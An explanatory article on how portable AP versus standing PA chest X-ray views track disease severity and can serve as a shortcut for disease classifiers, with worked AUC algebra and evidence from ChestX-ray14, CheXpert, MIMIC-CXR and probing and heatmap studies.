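# Portable anteroposterior and posteroanterior chest films as a proxy for disease severity in image classifiers

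## What separates a portable AP film from a PA film, and who gets each?

To take a frontal chest X-ray, a tube sends X-rays through the chest to a detector on the far side. Lung is mostly air and comes out dark, while bone, heart and fluid stop more of the beam and come out pale. Radiologists still call these images films, although they are now digital. Akhter, Singh and Vatsa (2023), in *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, put the number taken worldwide at 2 billion a year. The beam passes from back to front on a posteroanterior (PA) film and from front to back on an anteroposterior (AP) film. This direction, called the view, depends largely on whether the patient can stand up, and therefore on how ill the patient is.

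The difference between AP and PA films matters for image classifiers, programs that score an X-ray for each of several diseases. They learn from hospital archives, where AP films come disproportionately from sick people. A classifier could raise its score whenever a film looks like it was taken at the bedside and be right fairly often, without detecting any disease. How much real classifiers do this, and how much it harms patients who cannot leave their beds, depends first on how the two kinds of film come to be taken.

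### Who stands at the scanner and who stays in bed

The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* describes the standard examination as a PA film and a side view, taken with the patient standing and breathing in fully, and with the tube at least 72 inches (183 cm) from the detector. For the PA film, the front of the chest rests against the detector. According to *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease*, a good breath shows at least ten of the posterior ribs through the lung. The patient therefore has to reach the radiology department, stay upright and breathe in fully when asked. Some people who do this are not ill, since the College's reasons for a chest film include checks that regulations require for tuberculosis or occupational lung disease.

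For a portable film, the radiographer wheels a mobile unit to the bed, puts the detector behind the patient's back and fires the beam from the front. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* lists who should have one: patients who are critically ill or unstable, have life-support devices, cannot be transported because of their condition, have symptoms after chest surgery or major trauma and cannot manage the standard views, or need an immediate check for a collapsed lung after a procedure. For intensive care, *ACR appropriateness criteria routine chest radiographs in intensive care unit patients* (2013) recommends against routine daily films of stable or ventilated patients and reserves portable films for clinical reasons. Where staff follow this advice, the fact that a film was taken suggests that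 something happened to the patient.

Epidemiologists call the resulting pattern confounding by indication, an association that arises because the patient's condition determined what was done. The term comes from studies of treatment. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* gives the usual case, in which doctors prescribe a drug to sicker patients and the severity of their illness also worsens the outcome, making the drug's own effect hard to see. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives an everyday example of confounding, in which people who carry a cigarette lighter have more strokes because smoking leads to both.

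Illness keeps patients in bed, where films are taken AP, and it also fills their lungs. The AP view is therefore associated with disease, although neither causes the other. An epidemiologist estimating an effect would try to remove this association because it biases the estimate. A classifier is trained to predict rather than to estimate an effect, so it can use any association that improves its predictions.

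### Beam, machine, posture and department

"AP", "portable", "supine" and "inpatient" describe, respectively, the direction of the beam, the kind of machine, the patient's position, and the part of the hospital where the patient was. The four tend to occur together, and papers on this subject often use the terms almost interchangeably.

In ordinary practice, AP films are not always portable, and portable films are not always AP. The American College of Radiology accepts an AP film taken with the patient sitting for adults who cannot stand or might fall, so an AP film need not be portable. Patients also need not lie flat for a portable film. In its guidance on portable films, the College asks for fully upright films from cooperative adults, with the tube as near to 72 inches away as the room allows. It accepts supine or half-sitting films at 40 inches (102 cm) or more from patients who are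 unresponsive or cannot cooperate. A portable film can even be PA. In *Serum LDH*, a study of children with Covid-19, Das, Alkoteesh and colleagues (2022) used a distance of 100 cm for AP films and 180 cm for PA films, and described both machines as mobile.

The hospital department is the easiest of the four to overlook. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had 31,076 portable films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with a recorded department, 28,841 from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines. The emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images were archived with black and white reversed and with distinctive text about the patient's side and the portable scanner. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the ward films and 32.8% on the emergency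 department films. The researchers noticed the difference in machines only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

A classifier can respond to the manufacturer's image processing without having learned anything about beam direction, and it can identify films from the emergency department while ignoring beam direction. Applying a result about one of the four to the others requires evidence.

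### What changes in the picture

The shoulder blades are the most obvious sign of the view. They lie over the lungs on an AP film and clear of them on a PA film. *Addressing Chest Radiograph Projection Bias in Deep Classification Models* (Pereira, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes this difference and also compares the collarbones and the ribs, noting that the front ribs show better on AP films and the back ribs on PA films. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), a system that reasons about chest films from explicit measurements, tells the views apart by the fraction of each shoulder blade's area that overlaps the lung.

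The heart looks bigger on an AP film, and most of the reason is geometry. X-rays spread out from a small source, so the shadow of anything that does not touch the detector is larger than the thing itself. By similar triangles the magnification is

M = source-to-detector distance / (source-to-detector distance − heart-to-detector distance).

The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so it is closer to the detector on a PA film than on an AP film. This example uses the distances that Das and colleagues used and assumes, as round figures rather than measurements, that the heart lies 7 cm from the detector for the PA film and 15 cm for the AP film.

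| | Source to detector | Heart to detector (assumed) | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA film | 180 cm | 7 cm | 180 / 173 = 1.04 |
| AP film | 100 cm | 15 cm | 100 / 85 = 1.18 |

The same heart casts a shadow about 13% wider on a portable AP film than on a PA film. Turning the patient around without moving the tube would widen the shadow by only about 5%, and moving the tube closer without turning the patient would widen it by about 3%. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the two because the heart's distance from the detector enlarges its shadow more when the tube is closer.

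Measured differences can be larger. In *흉부 직립위 후전상과 앙와휘 전후상에서의 심장횡경에 관한 비교* (a comparison of heart width on upright PA and supine AP films), 박 (1980) took PA films at 72 inches and AP films at 40 inches of 165 healthy Korean adults. Mean heart width was 22% greater on the AP films in men (15.8 cm against 12.9 cm) and 19% greater in women (14.6 cm against 12.3 cm). The assumed depths may be too small, but posture and breathing probably account for part of the gap. A patient in pain or short of breath does not fill the lungs, and a shallow breath alone makes the heart look larger relative to the chest. *Changes in Cross-Sectional Area and Transverse Diameter of the Heart* measures this effect on CT scans, where beam direction plays no part. The heart took up 44.3% of the width of the chest after breathing in and 48.8% after breathing out.

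That percentage is the cardiothoracic ratio, and doctors commonly treat anything above 50% as an enlarged heart. In the Korean adults, the mean ratio rose from 43.0% on PA films to 49.0% on AP films in men, and from 44.4% to 49.7% in women. If the ratios are normally distributed, the published standard deviations imply that about four in ten of the healthy men and nearly half of the healthy women would count as having an enlarged heart on the AP film. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* therefore reserves the measurement for PA films. A fixed correction would not work because the distance varies from one bedside to the next. According to *x ray*, a Washington State University teaching page, magnification on portable films can reach 20%, and the amount is often unknowable.

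Lying flat also shifts blood towards the top of the lungs, which *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* describes as a normal appearance on a supine AP film and an abnormal one on a PA film. In an upright patient, free fluid around the lung (a pleural effusion) pools at the bottom of the chest, where about 175 ml is enough to show on a PA film, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of sonography for pleural effusion*. In a supine patient, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and shows only as a faint haze. *Comparative Interpretation of CT and Standard Radiography of the Pleura* notes that this haze is especially hard to detect when both sides have it, presumably because the reader has no clear side for comparison.

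Two small studies in the review *Advancement in pleura effusion diagnosis* give an idea of how much accuracy is lost on supine films. In one, with 34 patients, the films revealed 67% of effusions and wrongly suggested fluid in 30% of the patients without any. In the other, with 59 patients, they revealed 82% of effusions and wrongly suggested fluid in 18% of the patients without any. A pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung) is also harder to find on these films. A radiologist would therefore make some of the same errors as a classifier on bedside films.

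Finally, the two kinds of film can differ in the text marked on them. The American College of Radiology says every film should be permanently marked with the facility, the side of the body and the patient's position, and staff may add a word such as PORTABLE. These marks are part of the image the classifier receives unless somebody crops or covers them.

### How a classifier learns from radiology reports

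To train a classifier, researchers need many thousands of films, each labelled for the presence or absence of each disease. Paying radiologists to label them afresh would be slow and expensive, so most large collections take the labels from the reports radiologists wrote at the time. Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand, trained a simple program to recognise the words and word pairs that go with each finding, and used it to label the rest. The classifier's only input is the film's pixels, from which it computes a score between 0 and 1 for each disease. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's millions of internal numbers to move the scores closer to the labels, without specifying which part of the image to use.

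The labels also contain errors. A preprint of the same study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives results for the labelling program on 122 reports it was not trained on. The program mislabelled 14 of them. It flagged 34 of the 41 reports that a person had marked positive for pneumonia, a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that a test flags) of 83%. It left 74 of the other 81 unflagged, a specificity (the share of healthy cases that a test leaves unflagged) of 91%.

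Radiologists know the patient's history when they write their reports, and the labeling program counted pneumonia as present even where a report mentioned it only as a possibility. A label can therefore reflect the radiologist's suspicion as well as the shadows on the film. A classifier has no access to the history, but the appearance of a bedside film indicates some of it.

Turning a classifier's score into a yes or no requires a threshold, and lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on films from the US National Institutes of Health and tested it on new films from the same place. The AUC was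 0.750, so the film with pneumonia scored higher in three pairs out of four. When they set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the pneumonia, as a screening programme might, specificity fell to 25%, which means the classifier wrongly flagged three of every four healthy films.

Researchers usually report accuracy on AP and PA films pooled together, which can be quite different from accuracy on either view alone. If a classifier added a fixed amount to the score of every AP film, the AUC within each view would stay the same, because the films in that view would keep their order. The pooled AUC would change, and could well rise where disease is more common on AP films. With a single threshold for both views, the classifier would also catch more of the diseased AP films and wrongly flag more of the healthy ones.

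A classifier that did this would be using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Confounding by indication in the data does not prove that a particular model relies on a shortcut. The textbook example of a shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) recounts that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without drains, which come from the patients who still need the diagnosis.

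Zech and colleagues raised the same possibility for portable films and pneumonia, and added that testing a classifier at another hospital may not reveal this shortcut. Such a test should reveal a shortcut that depends on one hospital's machines. But hospitals everywhere use mobile units for patients who are too ill to move, so a classifier that relies on bedside films may still perform well there.

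## How strongly does the view go with disease, and how much accuracy can it supply alone?

A classifier that treats a bedside film as a sign of disease will keep its accuracy at a new hospital only if disease is more common on bedside films there too. In ChestX-ray14, one of the most widely used training collections, disease is usually more common on bedside films, though the strength of the association varies widely by disease. In CheXpert, another large collection, the label "pneumonia" is more common on PA films.

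### Rates by view in the public collections

ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 frontal films of 30,805 patients from the US National Institutes of Health. A program extracted the labels for fourteen findings from the radiologists' reports. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, Yayan (2026) analysed 67,299 PA and 44,805 AP films, nearly the whole dataset, and estimated an odds ratio for each of five findings. The odds of a finding are the number of films with it divided by the number without it. The odds ratio is the odds on AP films divided by the odds on PA films, so a value of 1 means no association between view and finding.

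After adjustment for age and sex, the odds ratio was 3.27 for consolidation (lung so full of fluid or pus that it looks solid) and 1.90 for infiltration (a vaguer term for similar shadows). It was 1.66 for pleural effusion, 1.63 for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and 1.19 for an enlarged heart.

The adjustment made almost no difference. The counts that Pereira and colleagues published for ChestX-ray14 give unadjusted odds ratios of 3.27, 1.91, 1.63, 1.61 and 1.17, in the same order. The average age in that collection was 47 for PA films and 46 for AP films, and when Yayan split the films into four age bands, the odds ratio for infiltration stayed between 1.74 and 2.04. Age could have mattered because radiographers often take AP films of small children, as *PadChest* (2019) notes in describing another large collection. The confidence intervals are narrow, but somewhat narrower than they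 should be, because the analysis treats each film as independent even though many patients had several.

The AP view goes with acute illness more than with disease in general. Its closest association is with edema (fluid in the lung tissue, often from a failing heart), which Yayan did not analyse separately. According to Pereira and colleagues, PA films make up 60% of the collection but only 12% of the films labelled with edema, 33% of those with consolidation and 44% of those with pneumonia. The PA share is 85% for hernia (part of an abdominal organ pushed up into the chest) and 84% for fibrosis (scarring of the lung), compared with 65% for films with no finding. This is probably because people can live with a hernia or a scarred lung for years and still be well enough to stand at a scanner.

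Some of the same films have a second set of labels, made for a 2018 competition organised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how 18 radiologists reread 30,000 ChestX-ray14 films. They marked any opacity (a pale area in the lung) that might be pneumonia if the patient had a cough and fever. They sorted the remaining films into normal ones and ones with some other abnormality.

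*Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs* (Nakao, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2021) gives the results by view. The radiologists found such an opacity on 1,614 of 16,129 PA films (10%) and on 5,492 of 13,555 AP films (41%). The odds ratio for AP against PA is 6.1, compared with 1.9 for the original pneumonia label across all of ChestX-ray14. Neither percentage reflects the rate in a hospital, because the organisers filled half of the set with films whose original labels suggested pneumonia.

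In Stanford's CheXpert dataset, the association is reversed. Among its 191,229 frontal films, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, found the pneumonia label on 2.1% of AP films and 3.9% of PA films, an odds ratio of about 0.53. Stanford's bedside patients are unlikely to have healthier lungs than its outpatients, so the difference probably comes from how the labels were assigned.

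### Sicker patients, image physics and reporting habits

AP films can receive a given label more often than PA films because the patients are sicker, because the view changes the image, or because radiologists describe bedside films differently. Yayan notes that separating the patient's condition from the effect of the view would ideally require AP and PA films of the same people, which ChestX-ray14 does not offer. The Korean study of heart width compared both views in the same people, but only in healthy adults. Other evidence gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes.

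In the *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020), which contains films from hospitals in 26 countries, AP films came from intensive care patients more often than PA films did. Among films with intensive care status recorded, the patient was in intensive care for 53 of 120 PA films, 58 of 64 AP films, and 89 of another 100 AP films taken with the patient lying flat. The status is missing for more than half of the frontal films, so these proportions are only a guide.

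The RSNA readings also suggest real differences between the patients. The radiologists had no clinical information, so a patient's history could not have led them to see pneumonia, yet they marked opacities on 41% of AP films and 10% of PA films. They could presumably recognize an AP film and may have expected to find more on it. A shallow breath can also make healthy lungs look hazier. But these effects alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the AP films probably included many more diseased lungs.

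Image physics should matter most for the heart, which looked enlarged on the AP films of many of those healthy adults. Yet in ChestX-ray14, by Pereira and colleagues' counts, only 2.7% of AP films and 2.3% of PA films carry the enlarged-heart label. The difference is very small, though Yayan may be right to attribute it to magnification. Radiologists presumably either allowed for the view when they wrote their reports or did not comment on heart size.

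Some labels can also be less common on AP films because air and fluid around the lung are harder to see when the patient lies flat. In ChestX-ray14, the pneumothorax label is slightly less common on AP films than on PA films (odds ratio 0.83). Missed cases may explain some of this difference, but the two groups of patients may also differ in how often they have a pneumothorax.

Reporting habits matter most for labels that name a disease. Shih and colleagues explain that "consolidation" and "infiltration" describe an appearance, whereas "pneumonia" and "edema" name diseases. These diseases can look alike on a film, and doctors tell them apart with clinical information and laboratory tests. *CheXNet* (2017), the paper on a well-known pneumonia classifier, likewise calls "pneumonia" the appropriate word for an abnormality when the patient has had a fever and cough, and treats "infiltration"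 and "consolidation" as less specific terms.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) gives an idea of how much the history contributes by comparing labels for a sample of films from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Two annotators who worked from the images marked pneumonia on 0.7% and 0% of the films. The rate was 4.9% in labels taken from the report's description of the film and 7.3% in labels taken from the radiologist's conclusions.

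This may explain the CheXpert figures. Janizek and colleagues quote CheXpert's creators, who meant the pneumonia label for images that "suggested primary infection as the diagnosis". An outpatient with a fever and one new shadow fits that description well. A patient in intensive care may have fluid, collapsed lung and shadows on both sides, and a radiologist may write only that there are opacities.

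The label counts are consistent with this account. In the counts from *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), 47% of films in Stanford's CheXpert are labeled "lung opacity" and 3% "pneumonia", or about nineteen opacity labels for each pneumonia label. In MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, the figures are 23% and 8%, or about three to one.

Two other explanations are possible. First, hospitals take many bedside films for reasons other than suspected infection, such as checking the position of a tube. More than half of the CheXpert films are labeled as showing tubes or other support devices. Second, *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* points out that how often intensive care units order films affects prevalence. A patient who stays for two weeks could add a dozen AP films, even if the radiologist names pneumonia on no more than one or two.

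The other explanation is that some reports mention pneumonia only as a possibility, and labelling programs differ in how they handle these reports. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, ran two labelling programs on the MIMIC-CXR reports. Both found pneumonia in 3.5% of the reports, and they disagreed about it in 17.7%. If radiologists hedge more often about bedside films, a program that counts only definite mentions will lower the AP rate more than the PA rate. The published rates by view are not enough to determine which explanation matters most.

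A classifier can use the association between view and pneumonia in either direction. It can improve its predictions by scoring AP films slightly lower for pneumonia when trained on CheXpert, and higher when trained on ChestX-ray14.

### A rule that knows only the view

The amount a classifier could gain in this way is easy to work out for an extreme case. Take a rule that gives every AP film a score of 1 and every PA film a score of 0, and does nothing else. Let a be the share of AP films among the diseased films and b the share among the healthy ones. The AUC counts a tie between a diseased and a healthy film as half a win.

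The diseased film wins when it is AP and the healthy film is PA, which happens with probability a(1 − b). Two films of the same view tie, which happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Adding the wins and half the ties gives

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.5 + 0.5 × (a − b).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two shares. The table applies the formula to ChestX-ray14, using counts from Pereira and colleagues. A film counts as "healthy" if it lacks the label in question, so many of these patients have some other disease.

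| Label | AP share with the label | AP share without it | AUC of the view alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 88% | 39% | 0.75 |
| Consolidation | 67% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Pneumonia | 56% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Infiltration | 53% | 37% | 0.58 |
| Pleural effusion | 51% | 39% | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 39% | 0.56 |
| Enlarged heart | 44% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Hernia | 15% | 40% | 0.37 |

For hernia, the rule does worse than chance because it scores the wrong view higher; reversing it would give an AUC of 0.63. For edema, an AUC of 0.75 is high for a rule that doesn't analyze the lungs. The classifier that Pereira and colleagues trained on the same collection had a pooled AUC of 0.90 for edema and 0.77 for pneumonia. The gain over chance from the view alone is therefore more than half the classifier's gain for edema, but less than a third for pneumonia.

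The accuracy of the view alone also depends on the comparison films. In the RSNA set, it separates films with a suspicious opacity from all other films with an AUC of 0.71. The AUC rises to 0.79 when the comparison includes only normal films, 82% of which are PA. Leaving patients with other abnormalities out of a test set therefore makes the view a better predictor of opacity.

Nakao and colleagues used this second kind of comparison. They trained a detector on normal films alone, to give unusual films high scores. Its AUC was 0.838 for films with a suspicious opacity, 0.704 for films with other abnormalities and 0.752 for both together. By the formula, the view alone would give AUCs of about 0.79, 0.65 and 0.70 in the same comparisons. A detector trained mostly on normal PA films could well give AP films high scores. The similar AUCs do not prove that this one did, but they make its pooled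 AUC weak evidence that it recognised disease.

The mix of views in a collection limits what the rule can achieve. If a disease is rare and occurs only on AP films, a is 1 and b is close to the collection's AP share, so the AUC is about 1 minus half that share. With 40% AP films, as in ChestX-ray14, the limit is 0.80. In MIMIC-CXR, 60.5% of frontal films are portable AP films (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*), so the limit is about 0.70, whatever the rates by view.

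The limit is lower still in CheXpert because most films are AP, so the view does little to distinguish one patient from another. *LaB-RAG* (2024), which describes a system for writing radiology reports, lists AP films for about 85% of the studies in a newer release of the collection. At that share, the limit for a rare disease found only on AP films is about 0.58. Pneumonia is more common on PA films in CheXpert, so the rule has to give PA films the higher score, and it reaches only 0.55.

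A classifier could do better than this rule by also using differences among AP films. At Mount Sinai, for example, portable films from the wards and the emergency department had different pneumonia rates and were taken on different machines.

The AUC of the view alone also does not measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose if it could no longer use the view. Kim and colleagues measured such losses for 24 patient attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses. For each attribute, they removed the part of six pretrained image models' internal features that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, then retrained the final step that predicts the findings. The average drop in AUC was largest for heart failure, at 0.018. For sex it was under 0.001, even though a small model could predict the patient's sex from the same features with an AUC of 0.94.

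The size of the drop depended mainly on the odds ratio between the attribute and the finding, which accounted for about half of the variation, and much less on how easily the attribute could be predicted from the features. The view was not one of the 24 attributes, but if it behaves like them, classifiers should depend on it far more for edema than for an enlarged heart. Removing it should also cause a smaller loss than its AUC alone would suggest, because tubes, posture and image quality provide much of the same information.

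### What pooled AUC adds together

When a classifier looks at the lungs as well as the view, its pooled AUC combines four kinds of comparison. The diseased and healthy film in a pair can both be AP or both be PA, or they can differ in either direction. The probability of each kind of pair depends only on a and b:

Pooled AUC = ab × (AUC within AP films)
+ (1 − a)(1 − b) × (AUC within PA films)
+ a(1 − b) × (chance that a diseased AP film outscores a healthy PA film)
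+ (1 − a)b × (chance that a diseased PA film outscores a healthy AP film).

Only the first two terms measure how well the classifier separates diseased from healthy films taken in the same view. For edema in ChestX-ray14, they cover 42% of the pairs. In another 54%, the film with edema is AP and the film without it is PA, so a classifier can rank these pairs correctly just by scoring AP films higher.

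A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 80% of diseased films and 30% of healthy films are AP. Within each view, the scores of diseased and healthy films are normally distributed with variance 1, and the AUC is 0.75, which means their averages are 0.95 apart. If the classifier adds 1 to the score of every AP film, the average scores are 0 for healthy PA films, 0.95 for diseased PA films, 1 for healthy AP films and 1.95 for diseased AP films.

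The addition leaves the AUC within each view at 0.75. But a diseased AP film now outscores a healthy PA film 92% of the time, while a diseased PA film outscores a healthy AP film 49% of the time. With the probability of each kind of pair filled in,

Pooled AUC = 0.24 × 0.75 + 0.14 × 0.75 + 0.56 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.49 = 0.83.

Without the addition it would have been 0.75. The classifier's published accuracy would look clearly better, even though the classifier has become no better at telling a sick patient from a healthy one in the next bed.

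The cost appears when a hospital sets a threshold. This is what happens if the classifier flags every film that scores above 1:

| | AP films | PA films | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83% | 48% | 76% |
| Specificity | 50% | 84% | 74% |

The classifier misses more than half of the diseased patients who could stand for a PA film and wrongly flags half of the healthy patients who could not, even though the figures for all films together look balanced. With separate thresholds of about 1.48 for AP films and 0.48 for PA films, sensitivity and specificity would both be 68% in each view. Studies of real classifiers have also found different sensitivities on AP and PA films, though a shift in scores is only one possible reason.

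A shift of 1 is arbitrary, and training could well produce a larger one. The odds ratio in the example is (0.8/0.2) / (0.3/0.7) = 9.3, which is high but realistic. It lies between the 6.1 for opacities in the RSNA set and the 11.5 for edema implied by the ChestX-ray14 counts. The pooled AUC is highest, at 0.85, when the shift equals the natural logarithm of the odds ratio divided by the distance between the diseased and healthy averages, or 2.23 / 0.95 = 2.3. Because that distance is in the denominator, the best shift for the view is larger when the classifier is poor at detecting the disease.

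The benefit lasts only as long as the association does. If the classifier with a shift of 1 is used at a hospital where half of the diseased films and half of the healthy films are AP, its pooled AUC falls to 0.73, slightly below its AUC within each view. If the association is reversed, with 30% of diseased films and 80% of healthy films AP, the pooled AUC is 0.61, even though the classifier detects disease equally well within each view in all three settings.

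Janizek and colleagues tested how the strength of the association between view and pneumonia in the training data affects a classifier. They built four training sets from CheXpert, each with 10,000 AP films, 10,000 PA films and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Pneumonia was equally common in both views in the first set, and two, ten and a hundred times as common on PA films in the others. By the formula above, the view alone would have an AUC of 0.50, 0.59, 0.72 and 0.76 on these sets. The classifiers trained on them had AUCs of 0.651, 0.624, 0.585 and 0.575, respectively, when tested on MIMIC-CXR.

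Accuracy at the second hospital therefore fell as the view became more predictive of disease in the training data. The figures come without margins of error, and the last two are close together. Some of the drop could have come from having fewer diseased AP films, since the most unbalanced training set had only ten. But every training set had the same number of films and the same overall pneumonia rate, so neither of those explains the drop.

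The statisticians Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe have proposed the covariate-adjusted AUC, which leaves out comparisons between views. It compares each diseased film only with healthy films of the same view. With two views, it equals a × (AUC within AP films) + (1 − a) × (AUC within PA films). In the invented example, it is 0.75 whatever the shift and in all three hospitals.

Because it is an average, it can hide a difference between the views. With 80% of diseased films AP, an AUC of 0.70 on AP films and 0.80 on PA films would give 0.72. It also doesn't measure performance at a single threshold, because it leaves out the shift that made sensitivity 83% in one view and 48% in the other. A study can show that effect only by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for AP and PA films at the threshold the hospital will use.

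## Do disease classifiers take up the view and the scanner?

Researchers have shown beyond reasonable doubt that a film's view can be identified from its pixels, and that disease classifiers encode the view internally. Neither finding means that the disease score rises or falls with the view. Far fewer experiments have examined the score itself, and even a perfect disease detector could fail one of the main tests.

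### Reading the view and the scanner from the pixels

Hospital records sometimes give the wrong view, so several groups have built programs to check it. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on films from CheXpert and PadChest and tested on 87,510 films from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The program identified the view (AP, PA or side) correctly for 98.5% of them, with an AUC of 1.00 for each view. Its input images were only 256 pixels along the longer side, so recognising the view does not take fine detail.

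The program classed some PA films of patients with large hearts as AP, and some AP films of patients with small hearts as PA. The heart looks bigger on an AP film, so a heart that looks large can be a sign of the view, of disease, or of both. Two radiologists corrected the recorded view on 3.3% of the hospital's films. Studies that rely on recorded views therefore probably put a few films in the wrong group, which would usually make AP and PA films look slightly more alike than they are.

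*Determination of Anteroposterior and Posteroanterior Imaging Positions on Chest X-Ray Images* (2025) reports an accuracy of 99.65% and an AUC of 0.9994 in telling AP from PA films in ChestX-ray14. The researchers first removed some films that a radiologist judged faulty or mislabelled. They also kept all of a patient's films in either the training set or the test set, and they note that earlier work on this collection did not clearly do this. One patient contributed 184 films, and a network trained on some of them might recognise the patient instead of the view when tested on the rest. For one AP film, a heatmap of the areas that most affected the result highlighted medical devices such as monitoring leads.

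Janizek and colleagues used CheXpert and the same type of network to recognize the view as they did to detect pneumonia. On new films, this type of network identified the view with an AUC of 1.0 and the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.9997.

AP and PA films look so different that algorithms can separate them without being trained to do so. *Evaluating the impact of view position in X-ray imaging* describes a procedure that sorted films by appearance, without using labels, into one group of mainly PA films and another of mainly AP films. Janizek and colleagues passed 10,000 chest films through a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. When they plotted the main differences in the network's output, the AP and PA films fell into different regions.

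Networks can recognise machines just as well. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward films and all 449 emergency films in the test set. Films from the two departments looked very different in the archive, which made the task easier.

This experiment shows that the department can be identified from the films, but it does not show that the pneumonia classifier used it. Using it would also have helped little, because the pneumonia rates in the two departments were fairly close and more than nine in ten films came from the wards. Predicting pneumonia from the department alone would give an AUC of about 0.51.

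### The view in a disease model's features

In a typical classifier, a series of layers turns the film into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer computes a score for each disease as a weighted sum of the features. To test whether the features encode the view, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict the view from them.

Pereira and colleagues built such a probe into a classifier for the fourteen findings in ChestX-ray14. Training normally sends a correction signal, the gradient, back from a network's output to adjust all its layers. Pereira and colleagues added an output for the view and blocked its gradient before it reached the shared layers. The view output could therefore learn to use the shared features but not change them, so only the disease labels shaped those features during training.

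The probe predicted the view with an AUC of 99.3%. The highest AUC for any disease was 92.6%, for emphysema. Pereira and colleagues concluded that the classifier was at high risk of using the view as a shortcut, which is a reasonable warning. But their network was pretrained on ImageNet, and Janizek and colleagues had found that such a network separated the two views well even without training on chest films. The probe's result may therefore be little evidence of what training on disease added.

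A control experiment can test whether disease classifiers encode the view and the scanner. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) ran one for race and sex in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They trained probes on the features of a CheXpert disease classifier and on those of a network that had not been trained on medical images.

| Network behind the probe | White | Asian | Black |
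|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The figures are the AUCs for recognising each racial group. The network trained on photographs did as well as the disease classifiers, and even a network with random weights kept much of the information in its features. For sex, the AUC was above 0.90 with features from the photograph network. Glocker and colleagues concluded that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a classifier uses an attribute. The score cannot depend on an attribute that is missing from the features, but the final layer may or may not use one that is present.

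A little algebra makes the gap clear. Let h be a film's list of features and w the final layer's weights for one disease. Before the classifier converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, the score is

w · h + b,

where b is a constant. A simple probe learns its own weights, u, and computes u · h + c. Suppose that AP and PA films of patients with the same disease status differ in their average features by Δ. The average disease score then differs between the views by w · Δ. The probe needs only some u for which u · Δ is large, and it is free to choose that u. It can predict the view almost perfectly even if w · Δ is zero.

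Janizek and colleagues tested whether the features that separate the views in their pneumonia classifier point in the same direction as those that separate sick from healthy patients. They reduced the classifier's features to the two main dimensions, fitted one set of weights to the view and another to the presence of any abnormality, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between the two sets. This shows some overlap, but the measurement is coarse because two dimensions leave out much of what the final layer receives and the comparison was not specific to pneumonia.

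### Heatmaps and the word PORTABLE

Heatmaps seem to offer a more direct answer, since they relate a score to specific parts of the film. The best-known examples for portable films come from *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* (2018), a blog post by Zech about a classifier trained on National Institutes of Health films. He divided each film into a 7-by-7 grid, calculated the probability of disease that the network would assign from each square, and compared it with the average rate of disease in the collection.

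On one film of a patient with an enlarged heart, the heart raised the classifier's score, as it should, but so did the squares containing the word PORTABLE and the marker for the patient's left side. On a second patient's film, taken on a regular scanner, the heart again raised the score, but the area around the marker lowered it.

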